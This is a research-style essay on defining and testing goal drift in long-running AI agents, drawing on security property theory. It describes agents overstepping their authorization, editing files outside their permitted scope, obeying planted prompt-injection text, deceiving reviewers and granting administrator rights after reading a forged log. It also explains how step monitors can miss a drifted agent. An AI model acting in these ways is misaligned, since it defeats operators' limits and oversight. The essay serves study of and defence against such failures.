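# Goal drift in long-running AI agents as a testable security property

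## Long-running agents, their goals and the records they leave

Goal drift is an AI agent's unauthorized departure, during a run, from the goal its operators set or from the rules they attached to that goal. Such an agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. These agents write software, manage files and prove theorems, and some now work for days with little supervision. An operator who comes back after a week wants to know whether the agent is still doing its original job within its original limits. Security engineers usually answer such questions with a pass-or-fail test, but it is far from obvious that drift can be tested this way.

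The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which is based on models directing their own processes and use of tools. They complain that researchers use the same name for systems with quite different abilities. The loop is a narrower criterion than either definition, and it is enough for studying drift, which requires only a goal, a series of actions and some time.

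In a hypothetical case, a software company gives an agent a week to update its product documentation for the latest release. The agent's instructions tell it to correct every page in the documentation folder that no longer matches the product, and to change no file outside that folder. It may read the source code, which it needs to check the documentation. The software doesn't stop it from editing that code, so the restriction exists only in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, described the same danger, in which a coding agent with permission to modify certain files respects the limit at first but later strays into forbidden directories.

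### The loop

A language model on its own turns text into more text. It becomes an agent through a harness, the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, runs its commands and manages its history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to follow a full cycle of the agent loop.

The harness first builds a prompt. In Codex, this contains general instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search), the folders the agent may write to, the rules for when it must ask permission, the current working directory, and finally the user's request. Each message has a role that ranks how much weight the model should give it, with system first, then developer, user and assistant. Operators usually put the agent's standing goal and rules near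 the top, in the system prompt. The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are integers that stand for short pieces of text, and generates new tokens in reply. The reply is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call, and control returns to the user.

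Codex sends the conversation so far with every request and does not rely on anything stored from the previous one. The goal can therefore influence the four-hundredth step only if the prompt still contains its text, or some trace of it in a summary. By then, the prompt also contains hundreds of commands and their outputs.

The note about writable folders is also text. Codex backs it with a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what commands can do, but Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool and that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. A sandbox around the documentation folder would make the machine enforce the documentation agent's rule. The agent could then break the rule only by finding a flaw in the sandbox, though an attempt would still be worth knowing about. Many rules are never enforced this way, and some, such as "do not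 describe features we have yet to announce", cannot be expressed as file permissions.

### Context windows, compaction and memory

The length of the prompt is limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can use in one call. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may fill it. Choosing what to put in the window has become an engineering problem in its own right, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes as getting the most use out of a limited set of tokens.

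The main way to make room in the context window is compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with something shorter. In early versions of Codex, the user typed a command, the model wrote a summary, and the conversation continued from that summary. Codex now compacts automatically once the token count passes a threshold. The replacement returned by OpenAI's servers includes an encrypted item that preserves some of the model's understanding of the conversation but that the user cannot read. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a milder measure, tool-result clearing, which removes old outputs that the agent could fetch again but keeps the record of the call. It also describes memory, which consists of notes that the agent writes to storage outside the context window and can consult later. Experiments are needed to determine whether a rule survives these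 processes.

The harness can also produce behaviour that looks like a change of goal. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the harness. Someone who saw only the unfinished work might well have concluded that the agent had abandoned its task. Harnesses contain many such fixes for a particular model's weaknesses, and the fixes become outdated as models improve. A measurement of drift therefore applies to one model in one harness and may not hold for another combination.

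### How long agents work unattended

In August 2026 dozens of agents worked for eleven days on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in the programming language Lean so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the work as largely autonomous. The accompanying timeline, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, records that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and no code beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Three months later Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reported that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering it. But the team started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas from the earlier run. Its harness also sent the lead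 agent 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going.

The agents stayed coherent over such long runs partly because of tools outside the models. Anthropic's first attempts failed when the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The eleven-day run succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of which statements depend on which. The team of 1,000 used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes.

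In both runs a computer checked the proofs, and in the eleven-day run a separate program confirmed that the final theorem was the intended one, so the agent could not have passed off a different theorem as the goal. The documentation agent has no equivalent check, because no program can decide in the same way whether a page of documentation still matches the product. The proofs are good evidence that agents can keep working towards a distant goal for days, but weaker evidence about what agents do with goals and limits that nothing checks.

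Agents run for far less time in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and times each turn from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand ran past 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from a figure of under 25 minutes in late September 2025, and the figure fell somewhat after mid-January. These sessions had a person at the keyboard and were recorded well before the runs on Fermat's theorem.

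METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model it tests, which measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can complete rather than how long it runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may never have run for eight hours at a stretch.

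### What a trace contains and what it leaves out

Each pass through the loop adds entries to a log, and the log of the whole run is its trace. On its third day the documentation agent might add an ordinary step like this one:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Reasoning summary | The source code sets the default timeout to 60 seconds. The page on connections still gives 30. Correct the page. |
| Tool call | Edit `docs/connections.md`: replace "30 seconds" with "60 seconds" |
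| Tool result | 1 line changed |

This step is acceptable because the agent may read outside the folder and it wrote inside it. If the path in the tool call had begun with the name of the source folder, a simple program could have flagged the edit without understanding documentation. Other departures would be harder to catch. Suppose that on the fourth day the agent stops comparing pages with the source code and only polishes their wording. Each entry would look as acceptable as the one above, and the only sign of the fault would be that the entries for reading the source code were missing.

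Bolin prints a real step from Codex that has the same structure: a short summary of the model's reasoning, a shell command that displays a file, and the file's contents. The step also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt but the user cannot read. The user's copy of the trace therefore has no readable version of the full reasoning or, after a compaction, of whatever the model retains from the earlier conversation. A trace also normally omits the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes between reading its input and writing its output.

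The record is much richer when a developer keeps the agent's written reasoning. Anthropic's timeline of the Fermat run includes long passages of such reasoning. In one, from the third day, an agent doubts its own claim that a certain statement is false in general, nearly softens the wording, then finds a counterexample and keeps the claim. The finished plan would not have shown this hesitation. Claude chose most of these excerpts, and some are cut short, so they show what such a record can contain but are not a representative sample of it. Written reasoning may also misrepresent what drives an agent's behaviour. For that reason, Arike and colleagues did not rely on models' own accounts of their goals and instead measured what their agents bought and sold in a simulated stock market.

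A complete log can also contain more than the model had in its context window when it acted. Someone who reads the documentation agent's trace on Friday can see Monday's instructions and every file the agent opened, but on Thursday the agent had only what the harness had left in its context. To judge a late action fairly, a reader needs to know what the context contained at that moment, which a list of actions does not include.

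Some observers have no trace of an agent's run. Anthropic cannot reliably group requests to its public API into sessions, so it studied API customers' tool calls one at a time. Drift is a change over the course of a run, so it cannot be detected from a single call.

### Prompted goals and trained dispositions

The documentation agent gets its goal from a prompt. Arike and colleagues call this kind of goal the "system goal" and the objective they pressure the agent to pursue the "competing goal". Because a prompted goal is a piece of text, the operator can rewrite it in a minute, and it has no effect on runs whose prompts omit it.

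A disposition is a tendency that training has built into the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to any input. It is present in every run, whatever the prompt. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Without users requesting it, Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to finish early also looks like a disposition, though presumably an unintended one.

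Prompted goals depend on dispositions, because text can direct an agent only if training has made the model inclined to follow instructions. This makes it harder to tell why an agent departed from its goal. Suppose the documentation agent fixes a bug in the source code. The rule against this may have dropped out of the context during a compaction, or it may still have been there but been outweighed by a trained readiness to repair faulty code. The trace would show the same edit in either case. Arike and colleagues make no claim about what goes on inside the model. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating a complex system as if it had goals wherever that yields useful predictions.

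An agent can also keep to its prompted goal all week while having a disposition its operators would reject, as long as its work never brings the two into conflict. This possibility falls under the larger subject of misalignment. In describing the OS-Harm benchmark, the Center for AI Safety uses that word for an agent that pursues goals other than the ones set for it. It distinguishes this from misuse, where the user asks for something harmful, and from prompt injection, where planted text tries to override the user's instructions. A broader definition fits long-running agents better, in which an agent is misaligned if it pursues aims or uses means that the people responsible for it would not endorse. By that definition, an agent that finishes the documentation by deceiving a reviewer is misaligned, even though it kept its goal throughout.

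The documentation agent's bug fix raises three questions about drift in general. The first is whether drift can be defined precisely enough that two people reading the same trace would reach the same verdict, even if, for example, a company engineer had left a comment in the file asking the next person to fix that line. The second is whether a trace can reveal drift when the agent's reasoning is partly hidden and the failure may be work the agent stopped doing without reporting it. The third is how much the company would learn from a week without violations about the agent's alignment, beyond its conduct in one folder.

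## What counts as goal drift

Nearly all researchers describe goal drift as a departure, but they measure it from different reference points, including an undisturbed run, the written instructions, an objective, a set of permissions and a plan. Two engineers reading the same trace can disagree in much the same way about whether the documentation agent drifted when it edited a source file. One compares the edit with the folder rule, which forbids it, while the other compares it with the purpose of the job and sees an agent still trying to get the documentation right.

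### What the agent departs from

Arike and colleagues describe goal drift as a tendency to deviate over time from the instructed goal, but they measure it as deviation from a baseline run. In the baseline, the model has the same goal in its system prompt but starts with an empty portfolio and receives no messages that favour the competing goal. They compare how well the agent's investments serve the system goal in the baseline run and in the run under pressure. If the agent does better under pressure than in the baseline, they record no drift.

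Evaluators can use the model's own undisturbed behaviour as a baseline instead of defining perfect pursuit of the goal. However, an agent that neglects its goal equally in the baseline and test runs shows no drift.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reuse the stock-trading simulation but compare the agent's investments directly with the goal in the system prompt. They score the agent's position at each step instead of adding up its past decisions, so if an agent buys the wrong stocks and later sells them, its drift score returns to zero. By that standard, a documentation agent that edits a source file on Tuesday and restores it on Wednesday shows no drift on Thursday. That may be good enough for files, but it would be a poor way to treat a rule against emailing customers, because a sent email can't be undone.

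In security research, *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines task drift as an agent changing its governing objective on its own, without authorization from an authenticated source, meaning someone whose identity and authority the system has established. It distinguishes this from refinement, in which the agent finds new subtasks that serve the same objective. An agent debugging an authentication bug may also update a related security library, but it has drifted if it starts optimizing unrelated database queries. Likewise, a support agent investigating one user's failed login may look up account flags, but it may not decide that the password policy is at fault and change it for the whole organization.

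This definition leaves room for unplanned work, but someone has to identify the governing objective. Siu and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a production database after being asked to free up storage. If the agent was still trying to free up storage, they call the deletion misuse of a capability, meaning a single bad action under an intact objective. If its aim had become destroying data, they call the same command drift. They acknowledge that telling the two apart requires a model of the agent's intent, and they regard this as a tractable inference problem.

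Siu, He and colleagues' own examples suggest that goal drift is hard to distinguish from a single improper action. Their earlier paper, *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), describes a cooking assistant that is supposed to find a recipe and order the ingredients. It browses cookware and adds a skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends a particular brand. They classify this as drift. In *Position*, a grocery agent that orders an expensive blender its budget doesn't cover has committed one improper action with its objective intact. The cooking assistant differs in that it browsed cookware listings first, but two careful readers could easily swap the labels.

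Other definitions do not require the goal to change. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, study agents that exceed their authorization while still pursuing what the user asked for. They write the boundary as B = (D, T, S, H), where the terms are the data the agent may access, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long it may keep working. A run drifts if at least one action crosses the boundary without an attacker's involvement. In their example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the contact record in the context is enough to write it, but the agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses the same term for an assistant that may only check a calendar for free slots but goes on to related emails, which its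 tool permissions allow.

A more formal approach compares the whole record with every acceptable way of doing the task. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, let G be the set of acceptable runs and x_i what the agent reads and writes at step i. Drift begins at step d if two conditions hold:

- For some run g in G, x_i ≡ g_i at every step i < d.
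- For every run g in G, there is a step i ≥ d at which x_i ≢ g_i.

Two runs are equivalent (≡) if they differ only in the order of independent reads or in the route they take to the same final state. If the definition is read literally, a run that meets both conditions at one step also meets them at every earlier step, so the onset has to be the last step at which it meets them. El Hamraoui and colleagues add that an agent may return to the task for a while after the onset and then leave it again. They also separate drift in which the agent only reads from drift in which it writes, because resetting an agent's message history does not undo its changes to the world.

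*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) defines drift as departure from the task as the user delegated it, which consists of a role, a goal and an evidence basis. This is a more compact reference than a list of acceptable behavior, since nobody could list every acceptable way to spend a week correcting documentation. An agent can depart from any of the three parts while each step looks reasonable by itself. If the documentation agent stops reading the source code and only polishes wording, it stays in its folder, and so within its role, but it no longer has evidence that the pages match the product. Under this definition, continuing after the task is complete also counts as drift.

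### Lost intentions and wrong objects

Most of these definitions combine two failures that may need different fixes. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, calls them commitment drift, in which the intention is missing from the agent's later contexts, and binding drift, in which the intention and its object are both present but the model matches them incorrectly. Suppose the company maintains separate pages for versions 4 and 5 of its product. A documentation agent that stops correcting pages and spends Friday tidying headings shows commitment drift. An agent that still intends to correct the version 5 page but makes the correction on the version 4 page shows binding drift. For commitment drift, Arjmandi proposes having ordinary code store and execute the plan. For binding drift, he proposes showing the model each goal next to its object, at a fixed place in the prompt,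 on every turn.

Arjmandi tested the distinction on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. In every condition, background code computed the plan the full system would have followed, without showing it to the model. A step counted as a binding error if the agent took the planned action on the wrong object, and as abandonment if it matched neither the planned action nor its target. Switching off the plan store raised the abandonment rate from 0.00 to 1.00, while the binding error rate stayed at 0.00. This result came from one game with three runs per condition, and one of the runs without the store gave no usable figure.

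The jump is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because without the store, the agent never saw the plan against which Arjmandi scored it, although its prompt still listed the active goals. Reproducing a hidden plan is a much stricter standard than keeping a goal. The system also completed no level in 52 runs, so the results can't show whether an unplanned route might have served the goal just as well. Binding drift did not appear in the reported results because code controlled which object each action hit, though an early bug that assigned clicks to the wrong objects did produce false signs of drift. The experiment therefore provides no measured example of binding drift, but the category remains plausible and useful when reading a trace.

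### Seven variants of the documentation agent

The definitions can classify the same event differently. None of the sources discusses the documentation agent, so the classifications below are inferences from their text.

| What happens | Arike and colleagues: baseline run | Siu and colleagues: governing objective | Cao and colleagues: authorization boundary | El Hamraoui and colleagues: acceptable runs |
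|---|---|---|---|---|
| The build fails, and the agent edits a build file outside its folder | Drift if the baseline agent leaves the file alone | One improper action, no drift | Drift | Drift |
| The agent rewrites code to match the documentation | Drift if the baseline agent corrects the pages instead | Drift if this has become its objective | Drift | Drift |
| The user adds a request | Drift, until someone reruns the baseline with the request | No drift | No drift | No drift, once the set covers the new task |
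| A summary drops the folder rule, and the agent edits source code | Drift if the baseline agent kept the rule in context and obeyed it | One improper action, no drift | Drift | Drift |
| The agent obeys an instruction on a web page to do something else | Drift | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Drift |
| The agent loses track and produces nonsense | Drift | No new objective, so no drift | No drift unless it crosses the boundary | Drift by the formula, though not by the description |
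| The agent aimed from the start to please the reviewer | No drift if the baseline agent does the same | No shift, so no drift | No drift unless it crosses the boundary | Drift only if its record fits no acceptable run |

The build file example shows that drift has to cover an agent's rules as well as its goal. The agent broke the folder rule in pursuit of an unchanged goal, and an operator who wrote that rule would still want a test to catch the edit. The agent could instead have reported the failed build and asked what to do, which was permitted. He et al. explicitly exclude such requests for clarification from drift.

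Rewriting the code is odder, because it does remove the mismatch between the documentation and the product. But the instruction is to make the pages match the product. In Arjmandi's terms, this comes closest to binding drift, since the agent still intends to remove mismatches but applies that intention to the wrong object.

A user who asks on Wednesday for an extra tutorial page has changed the task, and the agent should follow the request. He and colleagues treat the revised task as a new delegation and compare the agent's later behavior against it. The change covers only what the user asked for and had the authority to grant, so the folder rule still applies while the agent writes the tutorial. Outside pressure does not authorize a change. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests, includes scenarios in which such pressure widens a limited objective, and the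 agent fails if it treats the new framing as approval. In the experiments by Arike and colleagues, the messages never directly instruct the agent to change its goal, so an agent that changes course is not obeying a new instruction.

An agent has drifted if it keeps pursuing its old goal after an authorized change to a new one. Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with an emissions goal partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. A detector that checked only for changes in behaviour would have missed both failures.

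If a summary drops a rule from the model's context and the agent then breaks that rule, the drift is best attributed to the system of model and harness. Blaming the model seems unfair because it could no longer read the rule, but nobody had withdrawn it. In their earlier paper, Siu and colleagues derive the authorized objective from the user's original prompt, so losing the text later does not change what the user authorized. If drift depended only on what the model could still read, systems that lost the most rules during compaction would appear to drift the least. The repair probably belongs in the harness.

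Goal drift is an agent's departure from its assigned goal, and prompt injection, such as an instruction planted on a web page, is one possible cause. El Hamraoui and colleagues count planted instructions among the causes of drift, along with an agent's own overextension of a vague subgoal. Cao and colleagues exclude attacks because they want to know whether agents respect limits without outside pressure. Both choices make sense if a test records the cause, because filtering out planted text will not stop an agent from widening its own task.

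An engineer's comment in a source file, asking the next person to fix a line, falls in between. In the earlier paper by Siu and colleagues, an instruction from an unauthenticated source is harmless if following it serves the task. For example, a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F is harmless when the user has asked the agent to follow the recipe. Fixing the code does not serve the documentation task. So if the file counts as an unauthenticated source, obeying the comment meets the paper's conditions for indirect prompt injection, even though the engineer meant no harm.

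Behavioural scores can easily count declining competence as drift. In one experiment, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings to see whether it would imitate them. An agent that only produced more random strings would have received the maximum drift score, even though it had adopted no competing goal. El Hamraoui and colleagues say that drift is neither a crash nor merely a hallucinated answer, but under their formula any failed run eventually leaves the set of acceptable runs and so counts as drift.

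Menon and colleagues found a subtler version of the problem, in which several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. They counted this as drift because the prompt explicitly required use of the total budget and because the same models had recovered perfectly in other settings. This suggests that a failure should count as drift only if the agent has shown that it can do the work under comparable conditions. Those conditions should include a context of similar length, because otherwise a general loss of ability in long sessions will look like a change of goal.

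Incompetence can also hide drift, because an agent that does little has few opportunities to overstep. Among the 13 models that Cao and colleagues tested, Llama-4-Maverick crossed its boundaries least often, in 2.9% of runs, but it also completed only 26.9% of its tasks.

If the agent aimed to please the reviewer from the start, nothing changed during the run, and a test for change is the wrong test to use. The case resembles goal misgeneralization, in which training leaves a model pursuing a different objective from the one its developers intended. For example, a game-playing model trained only on levels with the prize at the right-hand edge may learn to run right instead of looking for the prize. He and colleagues use timing to distinguish goal misgeneralization from what they study. Goal misgeneralization is a property of the trained model, whereas they ask whether one particular run has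 departed from its delegated task.

### Adaptation or drift

Even when an agent's competence and authority are not in question, it may change its priorities because it is adapting to events or because it is losing its goal. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that current practice lacks a criterion for goal drift. Several researchers have proposed indices and monitors, but Richard and colleagues describe these as early and not standardized. They consider the distinction between acceptable adaptation and drift an open problem.

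A planning system that reorders priorities across several levels of command is working as intended if new intelligence prompted the change, but has drifted if it misread the commander's intent. The new priorities can be identical in both cases, and units further down receive new tasks, so a misreading spreads through the hierarchy before anyone can distinguish it from a correct response to new intelligence.

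The documentation agent can pose the same problem. Suppose that on Wednesday it stops working through the folder in order and spends the whole day on the installation guide. It may have found that the new release had broken every installation command, or it may have just kept elaborating the page it already had open. A full trace helps because a reader can check whether the agent saw the broken commands before it changed course. But Richard and colleagues point out that such records show which information was involved in a run without establishing which piece of it changed the behaviour.

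Comparing an agent's behavior with a baseline run is not enough to identify goal drift. If the baseline contains no broken commands, a sensible response to them will look like drift. The comparison is fair only if both runs contain the same legitimate new information and differ only in the pressure under test. Waiting to see whether a deviation lasts, as the monitor built by He and colleagues does, reduces false alarms from brief fluctuations, but it does not help determine whether a lasting change was a good idea.

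Siu and colleagues would presumably say that adaptation changes the means and drift changes the end. That works for clear cases, but one goal is often a means to another. A commander's means of winning a battle is a lower unit's entire objective, and correcting pages is the company's means of helping customers use its product. A day spent writing a better installation guide looks like drift if the goal is "correct every outdated page", but like initiative if the goal is "help customers install the product". An operator who wants clear verdicts should state the goal narrowly and accept that the test will sometimes flag useful work. The folder rule mostly avoids this problem, because an edit outside the folder breaks it whatever the agent was trying to achieve.

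### Goals that nobody wrote down

Suppose the agent corrects the documentation by deleting every sentence it cannot confirm. The remaining pages are accurate, short and nearly useless. The company obviously wanted documentation that customers could use, but did not say so in its instructions.

Whether this counts as drift depends on how each definition treats unstated intentions. A baseline run reflects them only to the extent that the model respects them when left alone. If the agent writes full explanations in the baseline and starts deleting them only late in a long session, comparing the runs can reveal the change, but only if someone measured usefulness. If it deletes them from the first hour in both runs, it has not drifted under the baseline definition.

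An agent scored directly against its prompt can appear to drift because the prompt is unclear. Menon and colleagues found agents that spoke as if they were following the system goal but still received non-zero drift scores, and traced this to ambiguity about whether the budget included stocks the agent already held. When the prompt made this explicit, GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly and consistently for the first time, while most other models improved slightly or not at all. The researchers suggest two explanations for the original behaviour. The agent may have been genuinely uncertain about what the operator wanted, or it may have favoured the reading that suited its existing preferences. Only the second would suggest that the agent was being pulled away from the goal.

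Under an objective-based definition, whoever interprets the request has to decide which unstated intentions to include. The earlier paper by Siu and colleagues assumes a function that extracts the objective from the user's prompt, but whoever builds that function must decide whether "correct" implies "keep useful". Anyone who draws up a set of acceptable runs has to make the same decision.

Cao and colleagues explicitly count violations of unwritten limits as drift. They set the boundary partly by professional norms, and one of their categories of violation is the "implicit red line", so reading a manager's mailbox can count as drift even if nobody prohibited it. This catches overreach that written rules miss, but it makes the verdict depend on somebody's view of the norms. In their benchmark, a language model first designed the scenarios and the forbidden actions. A program checks each run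 against the list of forbidden tool calls, so any two readers will get the same answer, but they may still disagree about what belongs on the list. When people audited 20 of the 648 scenarios, they judged the criteria for success valid in 70% of those they audited.

The company could write such a list for the documentation agent before the run begins, and include an item against removing correct explanations. If the company thinks of that item only after reading the trace, the deletions show that the agent failed to do what the company wanted, but not that it drifted, because it may never have had the goal of keeping the pages useful.

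## What it takes for drift to be a security property

Security theorists give the word "property" an exact meaning. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run of a program as a sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. "Never edits a file outside the folder" is a property in this sense because every possible run of the documentation agent either contains such an edit or doesn't. Properties differ in how much evidence it takes to show that a program lacks them, which largely determines what a drift test can look like. The theory was written for ordinary programs, so applying it to drift is an inference from the definitions.

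### Rules that one trace can break

A safety property rules out some "bad thing". Formally, P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a step i after which no continuation β can bring the run back into P:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σ[..i]β ∉ P

The bad thing therefore happens at an identifiable step, and nothing that follows can undo it. As Lamport explains in *Liveness*, a finite portion of the run is enough to show that the run breaks the property. If the documentation agent edits a source file at step 212, the first 212 steps of the trace prove the violation, whatever the agent does for the rest of the week.

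This is stricter than Menon and colleagues' score, which doesn't penalize a deviation that the agent later reverses. An agent that restores a source file has still broken a rule against ever editing it. A company that cares only about the final state of its files should write a different rule, such as "when the job ends on Friday, every file outside the folder is as it was on Monday". A single trace can show that an agent broke either rule, but an agent that repairs its own mistake before the job ends breaks only the first.

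*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft paper by Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), defines drift so that its absence is a safety property. P is a written profile of the agent's purpose and limits, and C(a_t, h_t, P) = 1 if the agent's behaviour a_t at step t, in context h_t, is consistent with P. The agent preserves its intent if C = 1 at every step and drifts if C = 0 at any step. Deciding C is the hard part, and the researchers do not assume that anyone can do it perfectly.

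A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning α has some continuation β that satisfies the property:

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

"After a distraction, the agent returns to its original goal" is a liveness property. If the documentation agent has spent two days polishing wording, it could still go back to comparing pages with the source code, so a trace of an unfinished run can't show a violation. Adding a deadline turns the claim into a safety property. If the agent has to return within 50 tool calls, a trace of 50 calls without a return is a violation. A job that ends on Friday already has a deadline, but if the agent starts to fail on Tuesday, the company relying on it may not find out until Friday.

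Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the documentation job, the safety property is that the agent changes nothing outside the folder, and the liveness property is that it eventually corrects every outdated page. An agent can drift through action, by doing what its goal or rules forbid, or through inaction, by failing to do what the goal requires. For drift through inaction, somebody has to set a limit on how long the agent may take before a single unfinished trace can count as a failure. The right limit might be 50 calls or 500, depending on the work, and the theory does not determine it.

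### Stopping violations and detecting them

Operators would rather prevent a violation than find it in a trace, but they can prevent fewer kinds than they can find. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* studies monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it just before it breaks a policy. It shows that they can enforce only safety properties, because the decision to stop a program can depend on what it has done but not on what it will do next. One of the paper's examples is a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, which the monitor can enforce by recording whether a read has occurred. A harness could enforce the folder rule even more simply, by checking the path in each edit.

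Monitors of this kind cannot make a program do its job. In another of Schneider's examples, once a customer pays for a service, the monitor blocks the seller from doing anything except providing it, but the seller can still stop and provide nothing. Similarly, a harness could block the documentation agent from doing anything except checking pages, and the agent could still end its run with half of them unchecked. *More Enforceable Security Policies*, by Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, analyses monitors that can also suppress or insert actions. A harness with that power could open the relevant source file itself and add the contents to the prompt, though this would not guarantee that the model compared them with the page.

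A limit on waiting time in seconds is a safety property, but Schneider's monitors cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after they stop the program. They can enforce a limit measured in execution steps. A drift test run on the trace afterwards can check both kinds of limit, so an operator can test for some failures that no such monitor could have prevented.

A monitor that enforces a stricter policy than necessary also enforces the original one, but it blocks some acceptable runs. In the extreme case, a monitor that allows no runs satisfies every safety policy. The least intrusive model in Cao and colleagues' tests was partway to this extreme, since it completed only about a quarter of its tasks. A drift test should therefore report how much work the agent finished as well as how many rules it broke.

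### Claims that need more than one run

Under Arike and colleagues' baseline definition, whether a run counts as drift depends on a different run, so the definition is not a property in this sense. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a condition on the whole set of runs a system can produce. One of its examples is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with access to secrets make no difference to what other users observe. To check one run, an evaluator needs a second run with those users' commands removed. A baseline run has a similar role in a drift test, since it shows what the agent does without the pressure.

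Clarkson and Schneider call a property "k-safety" if k finite traces are always enough to refute it when it is false. The claim that every run under pressure serves the goal at least as well as every baseline run is 2-safety, because one trace from each condition can refute it. But this claim is too strict to be useful, because language models normally sample their outputs. Two baseline runs with identical prompts can differ, and some will go worse than others. Almost any agent would eventually fail the comparison by bad luck, which is why evaluators compare averages over many runs.

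Clarkson and Schneider discuss averages in the context of service-level agreements, the contracts that specify how well a system must perform. A requirement that the mean response time in each run be under one second is a condition on individual runs. A requirement that the mean over all runs be under one second is a condition on the whole set, because a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast enough. The claim that an agent breaks the folder rule in fewer than one run in a thousand is also about the whole set. No single trace refutes it, and neither does any finite number of traces, because an agent with a low violation rate could still break the rule many times in a test by chance. A test can only make the claim very hard to believe.

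This affects even the folder rule. An agent that can write outside its folder will probably do so eventually if the company runs it often enough. So "never edits outside the folder," taken literally, is probably false for most agents unless a sandbox enforces it. One violating trace refutes it but doesn't show how often violations happen. An operator needs a rule about single runs to decide whether a run failed, and a rate over many runs to decide whether the agent is good enough to use.

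### Four properties to check at every step

The most detailed attempt to say what the rule about single runs should cover comes from Siu and colleagues, who argue that a secure agent must have four properties at once:

- Source authorization: the agent acts only on commands from sources that its deployer has authorized. The documentation agent violates this if it obeys an instruction that it finds in a code comment.
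- Task alignment: the agent's governing objective is one that it has permission to pursue. The agent violates this if it decides to redesign the product.
- Action alignment: each action serves the objective that the agent is currently pursuing. The agent violates this if it wipes the whole folder to get rid of one outdated page.
- Data isolation: information does not cross the boundaries between users, sessions, tasks or levels of privilege. The agent violates this if it copies the name of an unannounced feature from the source code into a public page.

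All four come from older work on computer security. For example, Siu and colleagues treat an agent that obeys planted text as a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority.

They want the properties checked at every step because later steps can be unacceptable even when the first ones were fine. In one of their examples, a legal research agent learns the sealed identity of a witness on Monday while helping an attorney with a brief. On Friday it mentions the name to an attorney on a different case team. The agent was allowed to learn the name on Monday, and anyone who saw only Friday's session would see a helpful answer. Benchmarks that reset the agent's context between tasks cannot detect such failures.

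In another example, a help desk agent is investigating why a user named Bob can't log in. It reads a forged support log saying that Bob is an administrator, changes its plan to granting Bob administrator rights, runs the command, and records the result in memory, where later sessions rely on it. Siu and colleagues say that each step breaks a different property and that a check on any of them would interrupt the sequence. This seems wrong for action alignment, which they define as whether an action serves the objective the agent is currently pursuing. By the time the agent runs the command, its objective is to make Bob an administrator, so the command passes the check. A drifted agent can pass every such check if its actions are checked against its new goal, so a drift test has to use the authorized goal instead.

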